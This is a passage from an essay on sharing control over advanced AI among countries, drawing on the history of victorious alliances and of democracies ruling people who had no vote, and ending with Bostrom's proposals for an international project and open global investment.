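MacAskill thinks a coalition is more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But it is also less legitimate and less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a war.

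### Why would the United States agree?

The United States joined Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, without substantial pressure from its allies, and the negotiations took only two years. That precedent is encouraging for sharing AI, but satellites mattered far less to military power than AGI would. The United States gave up little by sharing them, and it wanted to win a propaganda contest. In 2026, its AI policy aimed mainly at an American lead.

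MacAskill thinks the United States would still gain from partners. They would provide researchers, guarantee it the first claim on scarce chips, and share costs, which might reach a trillion dollars for a single training run by the end of the decade if trends continue. Some talented Americans might also refuse to work on a purely national project, especially under an unpopular president. Sharing costs is a weaker reason for a coalition if companies can pay for the largest runs themselves. Belfield thinks the biggest companies could, though each would be putting its whole business at risk.

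The allies could also put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so it could threaten to withhold them or sell them to China. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as Europeans built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Belfield notes that in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a €100 billion programme of AI research. But Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that Britain or France could protect them instead, so they would put their security at risk by carrying out such threats.

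MacAskill answers that the allies' threats needn't be very credible if they ask for little, since the United States would still control most decisions. He expects the United States to agree more readily if its leaders come to believe that AI could rapidly improve itself, because they would then expect other countries to take more extreme steps to avoid being left behind. But he thinks they probably won't believe this in time.

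Milder terms are more likely to be accepted, but they achieve less. Suppose the United States will otherwise go alone, with an 80% chance that power stays shared. Mild terms that would raise this to 85% have a 40% chance of being accepted, and strict terms that would raise it to 95% have a 10% chance. With the values used earlier (0.8 for the chance of avoiding disaster, 0.4 for a future in which power stays shared and 0.05 for one in which it doesn't), proposing the mild terms adds about 0.0056 to the expected value, and proposing the strict terms adds about 0.0042. The strict terms would add more if their chance of being accepted were above about 13%.

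Allies could raise that chance by bargaining together, as the European countries did over Intelsat. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington. They would need to act early, because the United States will no longer depend on foreign chipmakers once it has enough chips to build AGI or can make them at home.

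## Do victorious alliances hold together after their rival is beaten?

Allies have the most leverage while their leader needs them, and beating a shared rival can end that need. Since ancient Greece, some alliances have broken up within weeks of winning, while others have lasted for decades.

### Why winning creates disputes

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. In this balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state looks depends on its total power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. An alliance limits its members' freedom of action and may drag them into someone else's war, and they accept this because they fear the enemy more. Once they have beaten the enemy, these drawbacks remain but the main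 reason to accept them is gone, and the strongest ally may now be the most threatening state left.

Kenneth Waltz's balance-of-power theory gives more weight to strength alone than Walt's theory does. It predicts that after a victory the weaker winners will join forces against the strongest, while Walt's predicts this only if the strongest also looks dangerous to them.

The winners also have to divide what they have won. *Victims of Success?*, James Davis's report for a NATO research fellowship, gives two arguments that this will split them. Waltz thought that insecure states care less about whether both sides gain than about who gains more, since a partner that gained twice as much could use the difference to harm the other. William Riker thought that a coalition gains only at the expense of outsiders, so after a total victory, with no opponents left to gain from, its members start to squabble.

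The balance of power among the winners can also keep changing. In the mathematical model from *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021), these changes can undermine the winners' commitment to their settlement, but a defeated enemy that is still strong can keep them committed to it.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two winners share gains worth 100. One of them would win a war between them 60% of the time and would lose 10 in the fighting, so fighting now is worth 50 to it. If it expects its partner to outgrow it and leave it with only 30, it should fight now, because it can't trust its partner to stay generous after growing stronger. But if the defeated enemy would use the war to take back 40 of the 100, fighting is worth only 26 (60% of the remaining 60, minus 10). That is less than the 30 it expects from peace, so the peace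 holds.

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) ran an experiment in which allies who beat a joint enemy could then fight each other over the prize. They were more likely to fight when a peaceful split would have been unequal. Expecting such a fight also made the alliance less successful against the enemy. Letting the allies make unenforceable promises not to attack each other did not help. Players in an experiment risk far less than governments do, but governments can't easily enforce promises to each other either.

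### How often do alliances end early?

Phillips and Wolford count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other. These wars were more likely when power was shifting within the coalition, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. Twenty-six coalitions are too few to tell the causes apart with much confidence. A count of wars also doesn't show how many of the other 14 coalitions drifted apart without fighting.

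Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied many more alliances, in peace as well as war: 304 between two countries, signed between 1816 and 1989. Members broke 105 of these and renegotiated the main obligations of another 75. Only 47 ended as planned. Another 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and the other 44 were either still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same obligations.

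Leeds and Savun then estimated how much various changes raised the risk that an alliance still in force would end early because one member broke it or both renegotiated it.

| Change since the countries signed | Increase in risk |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power changes by more than 10% | 88% |
| The outside threat to a member falls by more than 30% | 62% |
| A member's political system changes | 53% |
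| A member makes a new alliance with an outsider | 226% |

Beating a powerful rival usually shifts power and reduces threat. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so together they would make an alliance about three times as likely to end early (1.88 × 1.62). The figure for threat is shaky, because it is statistically significant only at some of the cut-offs Leeds and Savun tried. They also say the last figure, for new alliances, is probably misleading, since a country that has already decided to leave an ally may look for a new one first.

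Inequality between allies did less harm than changes in their power. Members were 59% less likely to break an alliance between a great power and a smaller country than one between equals, perhaps because the smaller country got protection and the great power got something else it wanted. The risk of a breach was also 55% lower between democracies, though only 7% of the alliances, or about 21, joined two democracies. It was 62% lower if the treaty included cooperation on matters other than defence.

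Institutions did not protect alliances as Leeds and Savun had expected. Members were more likely to break treaties that required a lot of military coordination in peacetime, possibly because they quarrelled over these requirements before putting them into practice. In an earlier study of 207 alliances, *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, Bennett (1997) found that alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. If shared habits and offices made alliances sturdier, older ones should have been safer, though age is a crude measure of both.

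### Victors who turned on each other

In 404 BC Sparta and its allies starved Athens into surrender after 27 years of war. Thebes and Corinth wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. Sparta kept most of the plunder for itself, collected tribute from cities that had paid Athens, and put garrisons in places it had promised to free. Thebes and Corinth soon refused to send troops on Spartan campaigns. In 395 BC they used Persian money to go to war with Sparta, in alliance with Athens.

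The Balkan League broke up even faster. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912 and took nearly all its land in Europe. Serbia and Bulgaria had agreed beforehand on how to divide Macedonia. But the great powers created an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from the coast it wanted, so Serbia demanded more of Macedonia instead. Greece and Serbia made a secret alliance against Bulgaria, which had the league's largest army. A month after the peace treaty of May 1913, Bulgaria attacked them both. Romania and the Ottomans joined in, and Bulgaria lost much of what it had won. The Ottoman Empire was no longer enough of a threat to hold the league together, though it could still gain from the split.

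### Vienna, Versailles and Yalta

The four powers that defeated Napoleon came close to the same fate. In January 1815, less than a year after he gave up his throne, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, which they had just defeated, against Russia and Prussia in a dispute over who should have Poland and Saxony. Diplomats reached a compromise, and then Napoleon escaped from exile and the four fought him again. They renewed their alliance that November, admitted France in 1818, and did not fight one another until the Crimean War in 1854.

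Davis attributes this long peace mainly to shared aims. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, opposed taking much French land because a harsh peace would make France seek revenge, and he preferred terms that every ally would be willing to defend. Tsar Alexander of Russia wanted France to stay strong so that fear of it would keep Austria and Prussia close to him. His reasoning fits the finding that a strong defeated enemy helps keep the winners together.

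Davis looked at five coalitions of great powers that won wars between 1814 and 1945, and concluded that allies rarely fall out after winning. The cases don't fully support this. France fought Austria in 1859, three years after they had jointly guaranteed the peace that ended the Crimean War. Austria and Prussia fought in 1866, two years after they had beaten Denmark together. Davis replies that the second war was about who would unify Germany, rather than about land taken from Denmark. That is a good answer to Waltz's argument about gains, but the two allies still went to war.

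Alliances can also fail because the strongest member withdraws. After the First World War, the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a promise to defend France never took effect. Britain and France argued bitterly over how much Germany should pay, but they did not arm against each other. When France occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, Britain did not intervene. Davis calls this a success, though he says little about Italy and Japan, which were also victors in 1918 but were at war with their former allies by the end of 1941.

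The break between the Soviet Union and its Western allies after 1945 fits balance-of-threat theory better than Waltz's balance-of-power theory. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union and the only country with an atomic bomb, so under Waltz's theory Britain should have leaned towards Moscow. Churchill instead leaned towards Washington, because the Red Army was in the middle of Europe and Stalin was installing communist governments there.

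Davis thinks the decisive dispute was about how to run postwar Europe. In the autumn of 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, was still willing to let Moscow direct its neighbours' foreign policy, as long as those countries had free elections and open trade. Davis doubts there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a liberal democracy. Nobody can test this, and two countries so much stronger than the rest might have become rivals anyway.

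### NATO without the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz called NATO "a disappearing thing". John Mearsheimer predicted that Western European states would fear one another again, as they had for centuries, if they lost both the Soviet threat and American protection. Yet NATO has grown from 16 members in 1991 to 32. It used force in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s and invoked its promise of mutual defence for the first time after the attacks of September 2001. This record counts heavily against Waltz's forecast but less against Mearsheimer's, because American troops stayed.

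Celeste Wallander's *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000) attributes NATO's survival to the kind of institutions it had. Some were useful only against the Soviet Union, but others, such as its joint command, standard procedures and regular consultation, could help members work together on almost anything, so adapting them was easier than starting again. Davis reports that Wallander and Robert Keohane argued that an alliance is more likely to outlast its enemy if it also manages risks among its own members.

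Two other cases weaken this explanation. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, also had a joint command, but it dissolved in 1991, and all its members except the Soviet Union later joined NATO. Its institutions had mainly helped the Soviet Union control the other members, so those members had no reason to adapt them. The victors of 1815 set up most of their shared arrangements after winning. As Davis points out, allies may build institutions because they already want to keep cooperating, so the institutions may be partly a result of good relations.

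John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines why a dominant winner would accept limits on its own power. The winner could exploit its partners or abandon them, but if it binds itself with institutions that give weaker states a voice, they will resist it less. It gives up some gains now for an order that may still favour it when it is weaker. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly, because their allies can see how they reach decisions and lobby to influence those decisions.

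The bargain depends on the leader expecting to decline. Suppose it could take 80% of the benefits of the postwar order while its lead lasted and 20% afterwards, or accept 50% throughout. Accepting 50% is better only if the lead will last for less than half the time the leader cares about. The effort and expense of controlling unwilling partners would make restraint more attractive, as would the leader's own scruples.

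Russia later became a serious threat to NATO again. It seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which Finland and Sweden joined the alliance. In 2026 most of the strain on NATO came from its leader, the United States. Several European countries restricted American aircraft's use of their bases during the war against Iran, according to Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027*. In June, Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had berated the allies and begun a six-month review of American forces in Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* described an American withdrawal that was speeding up.

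President Trump also wanted Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. In September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that expanded American access and basing there but left the island Danish, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump: We discussed the future of US troops in Europe in detail*. Walt's theory predicts that such pressure would turn a protector into a threat, although no ally has tried to form a bloc against Washington.

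NATO held together. At their July summit in Ankara, members reaffirmed mutual defence and called Russia a long-term threat, according to the Bosnian broadcaster RTV Slon's *NATO usvojio deklaraciju u Ankari*. They also agreed that Europe and Canada would take more responsibility for defence. On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in Poland. By early December Washington had twice postponed its plan to cut forces in Europe, as the Romanian site Gândul's *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa?* reports, and Trump had assured Poland's president that he was committed to collective defence. Allies now expect Washington to cut about 5,000 of some 86,000 troops, rather than the 25,000 discussed earlier.

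The Europeans want the Americans to stay because they fear Russia, and the Americans have their own reasons for staying. A former NATO adviser told reporters that US commanders need the European bases to supply their forces near Iran, so the United States still depends on its allies for something it can't easily replace.

### What helped alliances to last?

The table gives rough judgements about five sets of winners.

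| Winners | Was one far ahead? | Similar governments? | Serious threat left? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta and its allies, 404 BC | Yes | Mostly | No | War after 9 years |
| Napoleon's conquerors, 1815 | No | Three of the four | Yes | No war among them for 39 years |
| Balkan League, 1913 | No | Yes | No | War after a month |
| The Allies, 1945 | Yes | No | No | Cold War within a few years |
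| NATO, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Not until 2014 | Still allied |

A remaining threat is the explanation that best fits which alliances lasted. NATO is the exception, since it lasted more than twenty years without a serious threat. Similar governments did not keep the four Balkan monarchies allied. But NATO's members shared democracy, and Leeds and Savun's results also suggest that democracies are less likely to break their promises to each other.

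The size of the leader's advantage doesn't predict the result by itself. Sparta and the United States were both far stronger than their allies, but Sparta kept the gains from victory and installed garrisons, while the United States gave seats in a joint command to its allies, which invited American troops to stay. Institutions probably helped hold NATO together, though the statistics on military coordination make it hard to say how much. We can't tell from five cases, chosen because they are famous, which of these features mattered most.

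### If AI put one ally far ahead

None of these victories closely resembles one in which AI gave a single ally a decisive strategic advantage. Sparta's allies could still raise armies against it, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Even the United States in 2026 needs European bases. A leader whose AI could replace its allies' soldiers, factories and scientists would have no such need. If its lead kept growing, it would also lose Ikenberry's main reason for restraint. A complete victory would also remove the defeated rival, whose remaining strength can keep the winners at peace with one another.

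A victorious AI coalition might hold together because its members could not leave. The closest precedent is the league that Athens led against Persia in the fifth century BC. Many members chose to pay money instead of supplying ships, which built up the Athenian navy while their own fleets shrank. When Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Members of an AI coalition that contributed only money could end up in the same position, so they have reason to insist, before the coalition wins, on keeping their own chips and keys.

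## How have dominant democracies governed people who had no vote?

Members of an AI coalition could insist on keeping their own chips and keys, but the countries outside it, where most people live, could not. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population. If their coalition gained a decisive strategic advantage, its voters would choose the governments that held power over everyone else. Democracies have held such power before, over colonies, defeated enemies and the peoples whose land they settled.

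### A free people as a despot

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain until 1858. He defended a democracy's rule over people who had no vote in it, and explained why such rule tends to go wrong, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of his *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861).

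Mill thought colonies such as Canada and Australia were ready for representative government, and that Britain was right to let them run their internal affairs. The colonies still had to follow Britain into wars they had no say in, so he wanted Britain to bear much of the cost of their defence and to open every public office in the empire to them. But he rejected a shared parliament because he thought people half a world apart don't debate together or know one another's aims. He also argued that no Englishman would want his fate to depend on an assembly that was two-thirds Canadian, South African and Australian.

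Mill defended despotism over the people of India and others he called "barbarous or semi-barbarous". He thought it was legitimate if it did more than any other government to help the people advance. He wrote that a country with its own despots gets a good one only by luck, but a civilised ruling country ought to be able to supply good ones all the time. He called rulers who didn't even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

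Mill set a demanding standard for colonial rulers but let them judge whether they had met it. He gave no test by which Indians could show they were ready to govern themselves. Sen notes that nineteenth-century theorists found it natural to ask whether a country was fit for democracy, and argues that a country has to become fit through democracy.

Mill's warnings about ruling other peoples have held up better than his defence of it. "Government of one people by another does not and can not exist," he wrote. He thought a people could either appoint able officials to look after another people or keep them as a "human-cattle farm". Voters at home knew too little to judge the officials' work, and when voters interfered, it was usually in the wrong place. In Mill's day many of them wanted Bible lessons in Indian government schools, which Hindu parents would have seen as an attempt to convert their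 children. Voters also listened to British settlers, because the settlers spoke their language and had friends at home. Even appeals to justice could help the wrong people, because Indian landlords could get a hearing in London and their tenants could not.

Mill's remedy was a permanent body of trained officials whose only duty would be to the governed. Elected ministers could inspect and overrule it but not direct it. He had the East India Company in mind and regretted its abolition, but the Company's record counts against his proposal. It went on collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, in which millions died. As Mill points out, later reforms left it little chance to profit from misrule. It still answered to nobody in India, however, and Mill himself called responsibility to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government".

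### Mytilene and Melos

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a subject city that had revolted, and to enslave the women and children. The next day many voters regretted it, and Athenians who sympathised with Mytilene got the debate reopened. The politician Cleon told the assembly that its empire was a despotism and that pity would ruin it. His opponent Diodotus argued that mercy would serve Athens better, because rebels who expected death would never surrender and a ruined city could pay no tribute. The assembly narrowly reversed its decision but still executed the men it held most responsible.

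Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral between Athens and Sparta, fared worse. Athens besieged it in 416 BC. The Athenian historian Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, reports that the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to live there. In the debate he wrote for the two sides, the Melians offer friendship, and the Athenians answer that accepting it would make them look weak to their subjects. A power that rules by fear therefore has a reason to be harsh even to people who don't threaten it.

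### The Bengal famine of 1943

Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine. The journalist Amit Roy quotes Amartya Sen contrasting this with Britain, where serious undernourishment was disappearing at the same time. The British government was responsible for both populations, but people in Bengal could not vote it out.

Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, describes how the crisis developed. Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Burmese rice. To keep supplies from an invading army, the British removed rice from coastal districts of Bengal and requisitioned or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. A cyclone struck in October. The price of rice in Calcutta doubled in the five months after November 1942, and in parts of eastern Bengal rice eventually reached about eight times Calcutta's November price.

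Officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta blamed hoarders for the Bengal famine of 1943. In August, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found only about a month's supply of food. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, 43 concerned rice. Sen argued in earlier work that Bengal had enough food in 1943 and that speculation put it out of poor people's reach, but Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real. Other Indian provinces didn't fill the gap. The government in Delhi had planned for them to send 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

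Leo Amery, the minister for India, asked the war cabinet for grain on 31 July. The cabinet offered at most 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Ceylon for instructions. On 24 September it refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill considered the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious for the war than that of "sturdy Greeks". In October the Statesman, a Calcutta newspaper, complained that censorship had until recently hidden the famine from the British public.

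This is close to what Mill's argument predicts. Sen's rule that free, independent democracies avoid major famines doesn't cover Bengal, because Britain still ruled it. Bengal did have elected ministers, but they had no ships, and their food minister insisted for months that there was enough rice. Ó Gráda suggests that democracies at war may be an exception to Sen's rule.

Seats in the ruling country's parliament may not be enough to protect the people it governs. Ireland had about a hundred members in the House of Commons when its potato crop failed in 1845, but few poor Irish people could vote. About a million people died in the famine that followed.

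Accountability explains the neglect during the 1943 Bengal famine better than it explains why India's other famines stopped. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870–2016* links five of India's six major famines in that period to dry soil, all but the one in 1943. Five other long droughts caused no famine. Three of them came after independence, which fits Sen's argument that democracy prevents famine, but two came under British rule, in 1908–24 and 1937–45. *Famines in India* attributes the end of drought famines around 1900 largely to better access to water. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) also challenges Sen, citing the Bihar famine of 1966–67 in independent India.

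### Settlers who could vote

Mill wrote that settlers need more restraint than anyone else in a conquered country, and that the government at home is usually better than they are. He named the French in Algiers as an example. France invaded Algeria in 1830 and declared it French territory in 1848. European settlers elected members of the French parliament, but Muslims could vote in these elections only if they gave up their status under Islamic law, and few did. From 1881 officials could fine and jail Muslims without an ordinary trial.

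In 1936 the French government proposed full political rights for a little over 20,000 Algerian Muslims. Settlers and their allies resisted so fiercely that parliament never voted on the plan. France created an Algerian assembly in 1947, but a mostly European group of voters chose half its members, although Muslims outnumbered Europeans about eight to one. Officials then rigged the elections. When Muslims got equal votes in 1958, Algeria had been at war for four years. Several hundred thousand Algerians probably died before independence in 1962, and the Algerian government puts the number much higher. Voters in France helped to end the war. In January 1961 three-quarters of those who voted in France and Algeria approved self-determination.

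Settlers did even more harm where they became the majority. Mill praised Britain for giving colonists the "unappropriated lands" behind its American and Australian colonies. He didn't mention the Indigenous peoples who lived there, though his own argument about settlers should have made him worry for them.

In 1830, when most white men in the United States could vote, the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by 102 votes to 97. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokees died when the army forced them west. California's Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1870, and the state paid militias that hunted Indigenous people.

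The US Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, though some states kept many of them from voting for decades longer. Canada gave all its Indigenous people the vote in national elections in 1960, and Australia did the same in 1962. But a vote gives a small minority little power unless other voters care about that minority, and Australian officials went on taking Aboriginal children from their families until about 1970.

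### The Philippines and Puerto Rico

The United States bought the Philippines from Spain for $20 million in 1898 and then fought Filipinos who wanted independence. About 200,000 civilians died, mostly from disease and hunger. But Filipinos elected an assembly in 1907, and in 1916 Congress promised them independence. In 1934 it set a ten-year timetable, and the Philippines became independent in 1946.

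Some Americans had always opposed having colonies, but others stood to gain from Philippine independence. Farmers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and unions wanted to stop Filipinos from moving to the United States. The 1934 law cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year.

Puerto Rico, which the United States also took from Spain in 1898, is still an American territory. In the Insular Cases, a series of rulings that began in 1901, the Supreme Court let Congress govern the new territories without applying the whole Constitution. By five votes to four, it allowed Congress to tax goods from Puerto Rico, even though the Constitution requires uniform duties throughout the United States.

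Puerto Ricans have been American citizens since 1917 and have elected their own governor since 1948. But the roughly 3.2 million people on the island can't vote for president, and their one delegate in the House has no vote on final legislation. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could deny island residents a benefit it gives to poor people in the states who are old or disabled. Puerto Ricans are divided over whether to seek statehood, independence or something in between.

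### Japan and West Germany

The occupations of Japan and West Germany after 1945 are the best evidence that a dominant democracy can treat people well even when they have no vote in its elections. American officials drafted a democratic constitution for Japan in about a week in February 1946. Japanese women voted for the first time that April, and land reform cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. West Germany had an elected government by 1949, and Japan regained its independence in 1952.

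The occupation of Germany began harshly. Rations in the western zones sometimes fell below 1,500 calories a day, and American policy at first discouraged rebuilding the economy. The policy changed in 1947 as American officials came to want a strong West Germany against the Soviet Union, and the country received about $1.4 billion in Marshall Plan aid. Japan and Germany already had industry, educated populations and some experience of elections, which made it easier for the occupations to succeed.

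Okinawa shows how much the occupier's interests mattered. The United States wanted military bases there, so it kept control of the islands until 1972, twenty years after the rest of Japan regained independence. For most of that time, Okinawans had no vote in either country's national elections.

### Were autocratic empires worse?

In some cases democracies clearly governed better than autocracies. While West Germany was recovering, the Soviet Union stripped factories from its own zone and installed one-party rule, and about three million people had left East Germany by 1961. Leopold II ruled the Congo as his private property until 1908, when Belgium's parliament took it over after a campaign by foreign critics. The worst abuses in rubber collection then declined, although forced labour continued. Portugal's dictatorship fought to keep Angola and Mozambique until officers overthrew it in 1974,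 and both colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

Larger studies are less favorable to democracies. *British Colonialism and Democracy* (Alexander Lee and Jack Paine, 2019) found that former British colonies were more democratic than others just after independence, but the gap later shrank. *Targeting Civilians in War* (Alexander Downes, 2008) found that democracies have been no less likely than autocracies to attack enemy civilians. Neither study settles how well each kind of government treats the people it rules. Most of the big colonial powers of the twentieth century were democracies at home, so there are few autocratic empires to compare them with.

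### What separated better from worse treatment?

The table gives rough judgements about six cases.

| Case | Vote in the ruling country | Rival power nearby | Independence in prospect | Settlers or other interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos, 416 BC | No | Yes | No | Land for colonists | Massacre and enslavement |
| Bengal, 1943 | No | Yes | Offered for after the war | War production in Calcutta | Two to three million deaths |
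| Algeria, 1848–1958 | Mostly settlers only | Not for most of the period | No | About a million settlers by the end | Unequal laws, then war |
| Philippines, 1916–46 | No | Yes | Yes | American farmers wanted it to leave | Self-government, then independence |
| Puerto Rico since 1917 | No | Not for most of the period | No timetable | Bases and business | Local self-government, unequal rights |
| Japan and West Germany after 1945 | No | Yes | Yes | Few settlers | Aid and elected governments |

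The people who were treated best had no vote in the ruling country, so a vote isn't essential to good treatment when the rulers intend to leave within a few years. How well people were treated matches their prospect of independence more closely than whether they had a vote, except in Bengal. But it is hard to say whether that prospect improved their treatment, because rulers tended to promise independence where they had little to lose by leaving.

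A rival power could lead a democracy to treat the people it governed better or worse. Japan's advance led the British to remove rice and boats from Bengal, while the Soviet threat led the Americans to feed and rebuild West Germany. The treatment differed because the United States needed the Germans as willing allies, and the British war cabinet thought it could do without the Bengali poor.

Decolonisation also depended on how much money and how many lives foreign rule took. In 1945 about 750 million people lived in dependent territories, and fewer than 2 million now live in territories the United Nations lists as non-self-governing. War had weakened the European empires, both superpowers opposed them, and rebellions made them expensive to keep. France gave up Algeria after conscripts had died there for years.

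A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage from AI would not need other countries' labour or goodwill. It may therefore be more likely to neglect them, as Britain neglected Bengal, than to conquer them for land, as Athens conquered Melos.

### Dividing $1,000 between a compatriot and a foreigner

Today's voters may care more about foreigners than the voters of 1943 did. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) presents the Global Universalism Survey, which asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries with 85% of the world's population to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two other people. In one question, the two were a random person from the respondent's own country and a random person from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. In others, they were a stranger from the respondent's country and a relative, friend, neighbour,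 or person of the same religion or ethnic group.

In the average country, people gave the foreigner about $375 and the compatriot $625. Under a standard assumption about how the value of money falls as people get more of it, this split implies that they valued a compatriot about 1.7 times as much as a foreigner. Across all the questions, people split the money equally in half of their answers and gave everything to the closer person in 15%.

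Across all the questions, the average share that people gave to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. But country accounted for only 8.4% of the variance between individuals, slightly less than in most of the surveys of values described earlier. People in richer countries were no more generous to foreigners. Asking people to do what was morally right barely changed their answers. VoxEU's *Moral universalism* infers that most of the variation reflects disagreement about what is right.

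Cappelen and colleagues also tested whether living in a democracy makes people more universalist. They compared age groups within each country, because the young have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than the old in some countries and a smaller share in others. They estimate that someone who had always lived in a full democracy would give the more distant person about 4 percentage points more than someone who had always lived in a full autocracy.

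The effect on generosity to foreigners alone was smaller, about 2 points (or $20 of the $1,000) after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it was zero. They also compared migrants who lived in the same country but came from more or less democratic ones, and again found no clear effect on generosity to foreigners. Even the overall result depends on reversing the answers of about 7% of respondents, who seemed to have given them backwards. Without this correction, the comparison of age groups isn't statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence tentative. Democracy may teach people to treat their fellow citizens alike without making them much more concerned about foreigners, which would fit the colonial record.

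The survey predicts opinions better than it predicts what states do. In rich countries, people who divided the money more equally were more likely to want their government to help the world's poor and to accept immigrants. These links were weak in poorer countries. Most correlations between national averages and a list of national outcomes that included foreign aid were not significant.

Americans, for example, gave a larger share to the more distant person than Germans did. Yet in 2024 the US government gave 0.22% of national income in foreign aid, while the German government gave 0.67%. The United States closed its main aid agency the next year. Rich donor countries together gave 0.33% in 2024, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%. Democracy doesn't guarantee generosity either. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, gave more than 1% in several years of the 2010s.

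If voters really valued a foreigner more than half as much as a compatriot, they would demand far more aid than this. But the people in the survey were giving away imaginary money that they couldn't keep. The war cabinet, by contrast, had to choose between shipping grain to Bengal and using the ships for its own armies. If governments promise to share the benefits of AI before there are any, they give up as little as the people in the survey did.

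## How could the whole world share in control and benefits?

A government that promises outsiders a share of AI's benefits can break its promise if they have no way to enforce it. Several designs would therefore give every country, or anyone with savings, some say over advanced AI as well as some of the money. They differ in who votes, who builds the AI and who gets paid.

### One project for everyone

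In the most inclusive design, all countries would jointly own a single consortium, and nobody else could build AGI. Writers often call this a "CERN for AGI", after the European particle physics laboratory, where each member country has one vote and pays according to its national income. A worldwide AGI project on the same terms would employ scientists from many countries. Governments would vote on how to use the AI and would divide the proceeds under a treaty.

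In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks an international AGI project could be fairer than a national one and easier for the great powers to accept. But he expects it to need huge sums from governments, take a long time to set up and attract spies. Espionage matters little in basic physics, but if an AGI project had staff from nearly 200 countries, spies could steal its models before anyone had made them safe.

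Founding a consortium also wouldn't stop others from racing. Bostrom doubts that any version governments would accept today could gain a commanding lead, so preventing a race would require every capable country to ban AGI projects outside the consortium. That ban would by itself remove much of the danger of a race, whoever then built the AI.

A narrower ban might be easier to accept. Forethought suggests an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Companies could then keep much of their business, though Forethought isn't sure such selective restriction is technically feasible. One obstacle is that autonomous coding is both a popular product and a large part of what AI research needs.

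### Shares that anyone can buy

Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which one or more companies would build AGI under rules set by the host government, probably that of the United States. Governments and citizens of other countries, including rivals, could buy shares in these companies, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

Owning shares would not necessarily bring much influence. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B, and founders might hold Class C. If 89% of the shares were Class A, 10% Class B and 1% Class C, and all paid the same dividend, the Class A shareholders would receive 89% of the dividends but have 7.5% of the votes, while the founders would have 84%. Bostrom would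 prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

He argues that his plan would still be more equal than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for stocks worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 0.96. By the same arithmetic, equal stakes for every citizen of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's coalition would give about 0.91. Open investment would therefore be no more equal, on this measure, than a coalition that shares equally among its citizens.

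People without savings could not buy shares, though Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy them for them. By default, the company would also pay most of its taxes to the country where it was incorporated.

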